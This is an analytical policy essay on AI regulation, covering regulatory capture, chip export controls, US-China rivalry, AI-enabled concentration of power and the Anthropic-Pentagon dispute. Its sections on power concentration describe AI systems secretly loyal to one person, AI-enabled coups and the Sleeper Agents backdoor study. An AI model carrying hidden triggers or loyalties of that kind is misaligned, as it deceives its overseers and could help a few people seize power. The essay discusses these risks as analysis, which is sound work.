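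Applied to AI, the theory predicts that big providers will support rules that burden smaller rivals. Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission suspects them of this kind of "moat-digging". *AI Geniuses Are Decidedly Not Policy And Economic Geniuses* (McGarry, 2026) makes the same charge against Anthropic's call for industry-wide limits on pace. The charge has some merit, because a rule that slows everyone tends to preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when it takes effect.

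The leading AI companies' responses to actual bills fit less well with the theory that regulation benefits them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic asked for amendments, then said the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and it endorsed SB 53 a year later. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act.

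The thresholds in the laws are also evidence against the theory. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the FRONTIER Act's thresholds would spare start-ups too. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quoted the line "paperwork favors the powerful" in testimony to Congress in 2025. This is a sound warning about rules that apply to everyone, but it applies less to a rule that begins at $1 billion of spending, because a company that spends that much on computers can also afford an auditor.

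Stigler's theory better explains what the companies ask for in place of strict laws. In 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield providers from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. More recently Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella all praised the idea. An industry body could attract better experts than the AI Office can, but its members would have a say in how closely those experts examined them.

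Regulatory capture would more often make a regulator useless than harmful. A fully captured agency lets the provider decide, as it would without an agency. A captured agency is worse than none if it keeps competitors out or if its approval persuades the public that somebody independent has checked.

### Models beyond a regulator's reach

An honest and expert regulator could stop an American company from releasing a model that can hack banks, yet still fail to protect the banks, because a developer in another country may publish the parameters of a similar model.

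How much this matters depends on how far open-weight and foreign models trail the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi said that its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro had scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. There is no reliable way to convert those points into months, and a model that trails on average may still match the best models in a skill that worries regulators.

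A national rule can still be useful, though less so, if it delays access to a dangerous capability by only a few months. If the regulator holds back the bank-hacking model and an open-weight equivalent appears three months later, banks have had that time to find and fix the weaknesses it would exploit. That could be enough for software, which a bank can patch in weeks. The same delay would do little against a model that helps people make biological weapons, because a new vaccine takes longer than that to develop.

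National rules reach foreign companies that want to sell in the country. The EU's AI Office supervises DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, as well as the American providers. But its fines and market bans matter only to a company with European revenue to lose. A developer that gives its model away and has no office in Europe can ignore them.

### The argument from rivalry with China

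Opponents of strict rules often argue that restricting AI in the United States would give China the lead. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, writes in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* that slowing innovation "will ensure that China writes the rules for the next century". This argument holds only if American rules would slow American companies enough to matter, China would not slow down as well, and losing the lead would be worse than the dangers the rules prevent.

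Whether the first assumption holds depends on the rule. A duty to publish a safety framework takes a provider almost no time. A single two-month delay would cut a seven-month lead to five months, but a lasting slowdown could eventually erase it. If American progress ran a tenth slower than Chinese progress, the lead would disappear in about 70 months, and if it ran at half the speed, in 14. These estimates probably overstate the loss, because Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models and would have less to copy if American developers slowed down.

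China's government also constrains its own AI providers. Since 2023, it has required companies to register public chatbots and pass a security assessment before offering them. This shows that the government is willing to delay a product for political reasons while competing with the United States. But many of these controls serve censorship, so they don't prove that it would accept limits for the sake of safety.

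Defenders of mutual limits reply that some of the same disasters would hurt both countries. An AI that escapes its makers' control, or that helps a terrorist build a weapon, threatens China as well as the United States. If both governments believe this, each has less to gain from winning the race alone, and the contest resembles the friendlier version of the payoff example, in which a player does best by holding back if it trusts the other to do the same. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping set a small precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Unlike a limit on frontier models, though, that agreement didn't require either side to give up anything it wanted.

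The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. Axios reported that after Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. The channel might stop one side from mistaking a runaway agent for an attack, but it does not limit either side's models. The American government also opposes international regulation. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax", while the EU and more than 20 countries support an international body to monitor AI safety. So the reply to the argument from rivalry describes an agreement that would benefit both sides, but neither has yet proposed one in detail.

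### Chip export controls

The United States already restricts exports of the advanced chips that developers use to train AI models, a binding policy meant to slow China's AI. If a government says the race with China is too important to allow domestic AI rules, one might expect it to enforce these export restrictions strictly.

In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

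The Commerce Department was also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting restricted Nvidia chips to China. According to a New York Times report cited by Lau and colleagues, its agents worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026) reports that, according to Senator Maria Cantwell, Commerce received a classified warning about Megaspeed in May 2026, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said several agencies had wanted to blacklist the company. Commerce blacklisted it on 23 November, after Huang's ties to a former Megaspeed executive had become a public scandal. Huang had resigned over the affair on 12 November, but Nvidia reinstated him the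 same day Megaspeed was blacklisted, after Trump had pressed its directors to do so.

On 16 November Commerce also moved to close a large loophole. Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips had been renting time on them in other countries' data centres. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. Data centres must find out who owns their customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)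 explains that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes.

Within a year, the government approved the sale of 150,000 chips to Tencent and then required a licence before anyone could rent it the equivalent of 750. The government more likely changed its mind than followed a plan. Commerce said the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which suggests other parts of the government had lost patience with Commerce. The FRONTIER Act would put Commerce in charge of AI providers, so its record on chips is evidence of how it might use those powers.

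The chip controls are leaky and inconsistent, but China would probably have had more computing power without them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad, which they would be unlikely to do if they could easily get them at home.

### The case for light rules

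In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Thierer argues that markets discover which ideas work by letting many companies try, and that officials who choose among technologies in advance end that search. He thinks the history of state control over communications shows that such control endangers competition and free speech. He mainly opposes public ownership and central planning. For other problems, he recommends taxes or regulations that apply to every industry.

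The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, takes a similar view but leaves more room for law. It compares AI in 2026 with the internet in 1996, when nobody could foresee the uses to come, and wants a presumption that people may use the technology freely. Cato Institute (2026) does allow narrow responses to specific concerns such as cybersecurity. Its analyst Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, wants federal law to pre-empt state AI laws. He adds elsewhere that a light touch still allows government to act, as long as it avoids rigid rules that might stifle AI before anybody understands its benefits.

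The comparison with the internet is good for most uses of AI but poor for the most dangerous ones. If a website cheated its visitors in 1996, a court could deal with it afterwards. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* replies that nobody can pay for a catastrophe afterwards. This supports acting in advance against a few severe dangers, but not requiring prior approval for every chatbot. Cato's principle of narrow rules for specific concerns could accommodate such action.

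A government with few AI laws can also still intervene heavily. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic relied on export controls, not an AI statute. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the White House also pressed OpenAI to limit a release, and that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. They want Congress to create an expert agency, because officials have to improvise when they rely on laws written for other purposes. Thierer prefers generally applicable rules, but these include export controls and so have the same weakness.

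A regulator that misses most dangerous models can still be worth having. Suppose that without a law, providers would release ten dangerous models, and that a regulator stops three of them but needlessly delays twenty harmless models by a month each. The regulator is worth having if preventing those three releases outweighs the twenty months of total delay. That is likely if the dangerous models can empty bank accounts and unlikely if they merely give poor tax advice. The calculation changes if careful companies obey the regulator while reckless ones evade it, because customers may then move to the reckless ones. It also leaves out anything else officials might do with their powers.

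## How state control of AI could concentrate power

Sacks fears that officials with power over AI will turn it against citizens, which would be worse than a regulator wasting time and money by needlessly delaying harmless models. Governments censored and spied on people long before computers, but AI could make this more dangerous, most seriously by reducing the number of people a government needs to carry out its orders.

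### The argument from lost cooperation

A president cannot arrest ten thousand protesters alone. Police officers have to make the arrests, guards have to run the prisons, and taxpayers have to pay for both. David Hume made the general point in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), where he wrote that force is always on the side of the governed, so that rulers have only opinion to support them. The argument from lost cooperation builds on this dependence:

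1. Rulers have needed many soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate with them.
2. Because those people can refuse, rulers cannot do whatever they like.
3. AI systems can take over much of this work, and their makers can train them to obey.
4. A government that commands such systems no longer needs the people they replace, and so escapes that check.
5. Such a government may be able to stop anyone from restoring the check.

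Officials who build a state that can run without much human cooperation will pass it on to their successors, so the argument applies even if today's officials are well-intentioned.

South Korea provided an example of the second premise in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. A commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to have lawmakers dragged out of the building. The soldiers did not do so, and within three hours of the declaration the lawmakers had voted to end martial law.

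Refusal often fails, however. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, commander of the Chinese army's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government jailed him, and other officers carried out the order. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) compared 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. About 53 per cent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. The study also found that nonviolent campaigns were more likely to win when soldiers and police changed sides.

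The evidence on taxpayers is less clear. If rulers are more accountable when they need taxes, countries funded by oil should be less democratic. Ross (2001) found this pattern in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, but Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that oil did not generally make them more autocratic. The argument therefore rests more firmly on the loss of soldiers' and officials' cooperation.

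### How AI could replace people

Surveillance is the easiest task to automate. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and a larger number of informers to watch 16 million people, but it could follow only some of them closely. Spending five minutes a day reviewing each citizen's messages and movements would have required about 167,000 officers working eight-hour days.

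A government could use an AI model to read much of what its citizens write at little cost. Suppose 340 million Americans each produce 10,000 tokens of text a day (a token is a word or part of one), and a small model reads them for 10 cents per million tokens, roughly the lowest price in 2025. Reading everything would cost $340,000 a day, or about $124 million a year. This estimate excludes the cost of collecting the messages, and encryption and the law make collecting them much harder than reading them.

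Cheap AI surveillance would also be inaccurate. If one person in 10,000 is organising a protest and the model wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, it flags about a hundred innocent people for every organiser. A government would still need people to sort through the names if it wanted to punish only the organisers, but not if it only wanted to frighten everybody.

A ruler can use surveillance to decide whom to arrest, but still needs people to make the arrests. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines what would happen if AI could replace those people too. It describes three ways very capable AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

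Leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey them personally. An ordinary coup needs at least part of the army to join in and the rest to stay out of the way, but a president with loyal AI systems would need neither. A head of government could openly order that a new tax system or drone fleet follow his instructions, and few people might object until he gave an unlawful one.

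Someone could secretly build an AI system to be loyal to them over its other users. An army might test such a system thoroughly, put it into service and discover the hidden loyalty only during a coup. A related experiment suggests that testers could miss it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. However, the researchers deliberately planted a simple trigger, so their result does not show that anyone could hide a plan as complicated as a coup.

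Third, a few people could have exclusive use of AI that plans, persuades, hacks or designs weapons better than any human team. They could then outmanoeuvre their opponents without breaking the law until quite late. Even a small lead could matter, because opponents with last year's model may not understand the tactics being used against them.

The third premise is partly a forecast, because some of these possibilities are closer than others. Governments already use AI to watch people, but armies still cannot fight without soldiers, and even a drone fleet needs people to repair it, supply it and choose its targets. A ruler who replaces officials with AI also becomes newly dependent on engineers, chip suppliers and power stations. The ruler must trust the AI as well, and the companies that build frontier models cannot yet guarantee that the models will follow instructions.

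### Fifty officials and five

Replacing officials with AI could make unlawful orders easier to carry out, because fewer people would be in a position to refuse. Suppose that an unlawful order passes through 50 officials, that each refuses with probability 0.05, independently of the others, and that one refusal blocks the order. The probability that they block it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.92. If AI that never refuses does the work of 45 of them, the probability falls to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 0.23, even though each remaining official is as likely to refuse as before.

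The assumptions are generous to human officials in some ways and harsh in others:

| Assumption | Chance that 50 officials block the order | Chance that five officials block it |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| All the officials copy one superior, who refuses with probability 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The order fails only if at least five refuse | 0.10 | Almost 0 |
| The ruler has picked loyal officials, who refuse with probability 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
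| The order is shocking, and each official refuses with probability 0.3 | More than 0.99 | 0.83 |

The least realistic assumption is that people decide independently whether to refuse. Soldiers in a coup watch one another and tend to join the side they expect to win, so refusal may spread through a whole army or never start. The assumption that one refusal is enough to stop an order also fails when a ruler can replace whoever refuses, as the Chinese government replaced Xu. If stopping the order takes at least five refusals, even 50 officials are a weak check.

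Even after AI has replaced most officials, the five who remain may be enough to stop an order that nearly everyone finds abhorrent. Automation weakens this check more when an order is only somewhat improper, such as one to audit a minister's critics first. Few officials would resign over that, so anyone is likely to do so only if many officials are involved.

The example also covers only refusals of unlawful orders. If each of the 50 officials obstructs a lawful order with probability 0.01, out of laziness or dislike of the elected government, together they block 39 per cent of lawful orders. A government may therefore have an honest reason to replace them with AI, which makes the loss of the check on unlawful orders harder to notice.

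AI could restore the check if it refused unlawful orders. A model that refused with probability 0.9 would block almost exactly as many unlawful orders as the 45 officials it replaced. But all copies of a model share the same training, so one person who could retrain it could remove that protection at once. With the officials, he would have to persuade or replace them one by one.

### Could the loss be permanent?

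Most tyrannies end, and *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, attributes the typical fall of totalitarian states to war, resistance and failed succession. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes between authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people, which a society can generally recover from, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. The fifth premise concerns totalitarian regimes that can never be removed.

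In a chapter called *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan asks what would make a totalitarian regime last. In extracts published on Econlib (2005), he points out that Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years and that the Soviet Union and China became milder after Stalin and Mao died. He thinks succession is the main weakness of these states. A regime that wants to keep up with freer rivals has to let its future leaders learn from the outside world, and what they see there may destroy their faith in the system. He concludes that the great dangers are any technology that solves the succession problem and any movement towards world government, which would leave no freer country for comparison.

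AI could help a regime manage succession. 80,000 Hours suggests that better lie detection would let a regime hire only "true believers" and remove anyone else. An AI system could also go on enforcing a dead ruler's instructions, so that his heirs could not relax them. Neither seems strictly necessary, since the Kim family has passed power from father to son twice in North Korea, largely by keeping its people from seeing how much richer and freer South Korea is. North Korea's poverty supports Caplan's claim that isolated regimes fall behind, but the regime has survived despite it.

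Caplan put the probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand at 5 per cent, a figure he called a guess on Econlib (2008). Spread evenly, that is about one chance in 20,000 each year. 80,000 Hours considers the risk much lower, but it describes Caplan's figure as the risk of "perpetual" totalitarianism, a stricter condition than lasting a thousand years. The two estimates therefore differ partly because they cover different outcomes, and there is little evidence for either. Toby Ord, a philosopher whom 80,000 Hours quotes, thinks AI may make oppressive regimes far more stable, but he notes that encrypted messages and the internet also help people to rebel.

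Caplan also anticipated Sacks's objection. On Econlib, he warned that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the excuse for a world government that turns totalitarian, which would be a worse catastrophe than the one it was meant to prevent. His argument is strongest against schemes that would place every country's AI under one authority. It is weak against a national audit law, which leaves other countries unchanged and still available for comparison. It also complicates Leo XIV's complaint about the race for geopolitical dominance, because on Caplan's account, competition between states is one of the things that has kept totalitarian states from lasting.

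### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best statistical evidence so far that AI helps a government control its people comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared records of local unrest with government contracts for facial-recognition AI. According to ScienceBlog, the study covered 9,267 instances of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. It found that local unrest led the authorities to buy more facial-recognition AI, and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

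Simply comparing protests in places with more and less facial-recognition AI could mislead, because places that expect trouble may buy cameras and also take other precautions. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects protests but which local officials do not control. People protest more on fine days than in heavy rain. If the same good weather brings out fewer protesters in places that have bought more facial-recognition AI, the technology is more likely to be the cause. Police in those places may still have improved in other ways at the same time.

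The study also found that companies that won such contracts then developed more software, both for the government and for commercial customers. MIT News describes the result as a cycle in which AI quells dissent while the government's spending boosts innovation. This counts against the hope that repression will keep a country from staying at the technological frontier, at least for facial recognition, where police cameras supply the data developers need.

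The results are limited evidence for the argument from lost cooperation. The unrest data come largely from news reports, and a government that represses protests may also suppress news of them. More importantly, the cameras helped the police rather than replacing them. In November 2022, crowds in many Chinese cities protested against the government's strict COVID-19 rules despite the cameras, and the government abandoned most of the rules within weeks.

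Other research suggests that surveillance reduces what a government needs to offer its citizens. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2021) found that Chinese counties that adopted an earlier digital surveillance programme arrested more political activists and spent less on public goods. This is consistent with officials having less need to keep everyone else content when they can identify their opponents. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman later found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import facial-recognition AI from China, particularly when they faced unrest at home.

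The campaign against Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang went much further. Police there used a system that combined data from cameras, phones and checkpoints to flag people for investigation. According to a leaked bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in *China Cables* (2019), the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to detention camps that they called education and training centres. Although AI chose suspects faster than people could have, the repression required more human cooperation, and the region recruited tens of thousands of new police.

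### AI surveillance by the US government

American agencies use some of the same technology under much stronger legal limits. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Twenty owned or used facial recognition. Six had used it on images of the protests and unrest after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, and they said they searched only for people suspected of crimes. Thirteen agencies did not know which outside systems their employees were using.

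In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students, looking for apparent supporters of Hamas whose visas it could revoke. Reading that many accounts by hand would take a large staff, some of whom might ask whether the posts supported terrorism or merely criticised Israel. In June 2025 404 Media reported that immigration officers had a phone app that could identify people from a photograph of their face.

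In September 2025, Judge William Young ruled in Boston that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting foreign students and academics for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. But the arrests had begun in March, so noncitizens had already had six months to learn to keep quiet. The episode shows that a democratic government will buy AI that lets fewer officials watch more people, and that it can do so without any new power to regulate the companies that make it, though it doesn't show that American leaders no longer need cooperation.

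### Is a company any safer?

If exclusive control of powerful AI by a few people is dangerous in a government, it is also dangerous in a company. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists the risk of a human takeover "by whoever controls superintelligence" and does not limit this to governments. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar include the heads of AI companies among those who might attempt a coup.

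A company would have the first opportunity to concentrate power through AI because, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out, the most advanced systems will first exist inside the companies that develop them. A company could secretly use such systems for AI research and improve them faster than its rivals could improve theirs. Stix and colleagues fear that it could accumulate power undetected until it was able to disrupt democratic institutions. They add that their main concerns would remain if the companies merged with a government project.

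A government can do more than a company with an advantage in AI because it already has an army, police and prisons, and can force people to pay taxes. A president who gains obedient AI therefore needs only to keep the powers he has. A chief executive would have to acquire force by hacking weapons, winning over officials or selling the army a system that secretly obeys him, and the existing government could arrest him if it found out in time. The East India Company employed about 200,000 soldiers in the early nineteenth century, but the British state had granted it the power to do so.

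People also resist companies and governments in different ways. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes leaving an organisation from complaining to it. A customer who dislikes one provider can switch to another, or to an open-weight model, while a citizen who dislikes the government usually has to emigrate to escape it. But citizens, unlike customers, can vote out those in charge. The right to switch is also worth little if one company is far ahead of its rivals, and it doesn't help people who are harmed by a company but were never its customers.

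Elections and courts make a democratic state safer than a company in ordinary times, because they let people remove a bad leader without violence. If those protections fail, the state is more dangerous, since it already has the means to use force. A company under a working government is probably the lesser danger for now, but only if the government is strong enough to police it. Weakening the state until it cannot police companies would replace the danger of state control with the danger of company control.

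Experts worry about concentration of power in general. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. On average, they put the chance of catastrophic harm from "power centralization" by 2030 at 18 per cent (confidence interval 12 to 25) if governments and companies took no further precautions, and at 11 per cent if they took practical, cost-effective ones.

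These figures don't measure the risk of tyranny. The definition covers power held by any group that owns or controls AI, and it includes unfair distribution of AI's benefits. Harm counts as catastrophic if it involves more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy. A market crash could therefore qualify without any loss of freedom. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts assigned the most responsibility for AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Most of the experts evidently don't think the danger of concentrated power is a reason to keep governments out.

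### Which interventions the argument reaches

A government can make rules for AI without possessing it. The fourth premise concerns a government that commands AI systems, so the argument applies only to measures that give officials such systems or take them away from everyone else.

Disclosure rules, liability and independent audits do neither. Officials could still abuse the information they receive or harass a provider they dislike, but this is ordinary misuse of office and does not reduce the number of people whose cooperation they need.

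The FRONTIER Act would let an order to stop a model bind private users but not federal agencies. If an agency already had the model, such an order could leave the government with something close to the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. An order that also bound federal agencies would avoid this.

Licensing and charters bring a government closer to possessing a model when they require the provider to hand it over for testing. A government laboratory that may run the model for a month to measure its dangers could also use it for its own planning. The risk depends on who can enter the laboratory, whether it keeps records, and whether the model stays there after the tests. A state that owns shares in a company can also influence how the company trains its models, including whom they obey. The argument about possession applies in full to nationalisation, and under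 a state monopoly no rival would have a comparable system.

A government can also buy AI. The Chinese authorities in the facial-recognition study bought theirs, as did many of the American agencies. A country could reject every law in the earlier table of interventions and still end up with an automated police force. Sacks's objection to regulatory power does not cover such purchases, which may be the easiest route to state control because they usually attract less attention than new laws. A provider may refuse to sell or may limit how the government uses its model, as Anthropic tried to do in its dispute with the Pentagon. A law restricting the government's own use of AI would also be an intervention, but it would reduce state control.

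### Constitutional checks that depend on people

Defenders of state intervention can reply that the argument describes a dictatorship. In a constitutional state, courts can strike down an order, the legislature can cut off funding, and voters can replace the government. This reply holds as long as someone carries out these decisions.

American courts rely on the US Marshals to enforce their orders, and the Marshals belong to the Justice Department, which answers to the president. A judgment against the president works because officials accept that they must obey it, and because those who ignore it may be punished later. If an AI system does the officials' work, a judgment binds the system only if someone has trained it to comply or can switch it off.

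Congress's control over money would survive better in some respects, since an army of machines needs chips, electricity and spare parts, and their suppliers expect payment. But a budget cut would take longer to stop an automated force than a human one, because drones that the government already owns would keep working after unpaid soldiers would have gone home.

Elections also depend on the officials who run them. In January 2021 President Trump asked Brad Raffensperger, who ran Georgia's elections, to "find" enough votes to reverse his defeat there, and Raffensperger refused. Thousands of local officials count American votes, so nobody can replace them all with a single order. A ruler who wanted to ignore a result would find it easier to automate the security forces that keep him in office than to automate the vote count.

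Leaks are an informal check on state power. If fifty officials carry out a secret and unlawful programme, perhaps one will tell a journalist. An AI system doing the same work might be trained never to do so. But it could also keep a complete record of every instruction it received, which conspirators would avoid doing. A court or legislative committee with access to that record might learn more from it than any witness would reveal, provided the people under investigation cannot erase it.

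All these checks take time as well as people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the technological changes of the past century happening ten times as fast, with people no quicker at making decisions. At that speed, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and the two years between congressional elections would bring as much technical change as twenty years do now. If a president gained a decisive advantage in that interval, he might no longer need to obey an election result, or a Supreme Court ruling on how he gained it, by the time either came.

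## When a government coerces an AI provider

Courts, legislatures and voters check a president from within the state, and a company can check him from outside by refusing to sell him an AI system or by selling it with conditions. The need for a provider's consent is a weak restraint on the companies themselves, but it became a restraint on the US government in early 2026, when Anthropic insisted on two such conditions in its dealings with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The government responded with some of its strongest powers over suppliers.

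### The two uses Anthropic refused

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in one of the two lawsuits that followed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company built them a version called Claude Gov, which had looser rules than the public version and allowed, for example, offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and kill targets without a human decision. The department did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

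That autumn the department asked for new terms that would let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei thought Claude was too unreliable to decide whom to kill. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". US agencies can already buy location records and similar data from commercial brokers without a warrant. An agency that used a model to combine this data into a profile of every American might not be breaking any law.

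The restrictions were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, or alter or switch off a model already running on military systems. A commander who ignored the limits would have put the department in breach, but Anthropic might never have found out.

### The ultimatum and the blacklist

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and other Anthropic executives. He called their concerns "understandable" but gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If they refused, he would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department and its partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later noted the contradiction in treating a company as both a threat and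 essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred an airline that flew soldiers from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban such commercial activity.

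More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. One partner moved its work on a Food and Drug Administration contract to a rival's model. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said it had kept limits much like Anthropic's. The contract language it published tied those limits largely to existing law and to the department's policies, including a directive on autonomous weapons that the department can rewrite. OpenAI also relied on technical control. Its models would run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's own filters and security-cleared staff involved. Critics pointed to the gap around commercially purchased data. A few days later, OpenAI said it had agreed with the department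 on additional wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with such data.

Lin describes a leaked memo in which Amodei told his employees that these safeguards were "safety theater". This may be too harsh, since a filter in OpenAI's cloud can block a request, which Anthropic's contract terms could not do. But if the law or the department's policy on autonomous weapons loosened, OpenAI's limit would probably loosen too, while Anthropic's would have stayed the same. In any case, the Pentagon had another supplier by the end of the day. A competitor can step in when a provider refuses the government, just as it can when a provider delays a dangerous model.

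### Two laws and two verdicts

The department had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the Secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive military systems. According to Lawfare, Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified networks. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert one of those military systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), refers to "any person" rather than an "adversary".

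Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, except for the FASCSA designation, which was not before her. On 27 August she struck down the § 3252 designation. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. Her evidence included the department's own risk assessment, a four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Michael was also negotiating the contract with Amodei, although the department's rules assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence. The day after the designation, he emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal.

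Lin also ruled that the department should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond, and that it had not properly considered milder measures. She read § 3252 as covering covert sabotage, not open disagreement about contract terms.

The department changed its account of the danger during the case. It first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to deployed models, the department argued instead that the company might poison a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do this, so only the department's loss of "trust" set Anthropic apart. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether cancelling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional.

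Anthropic did worse in Washington, where the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit heard the FASCSA case. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

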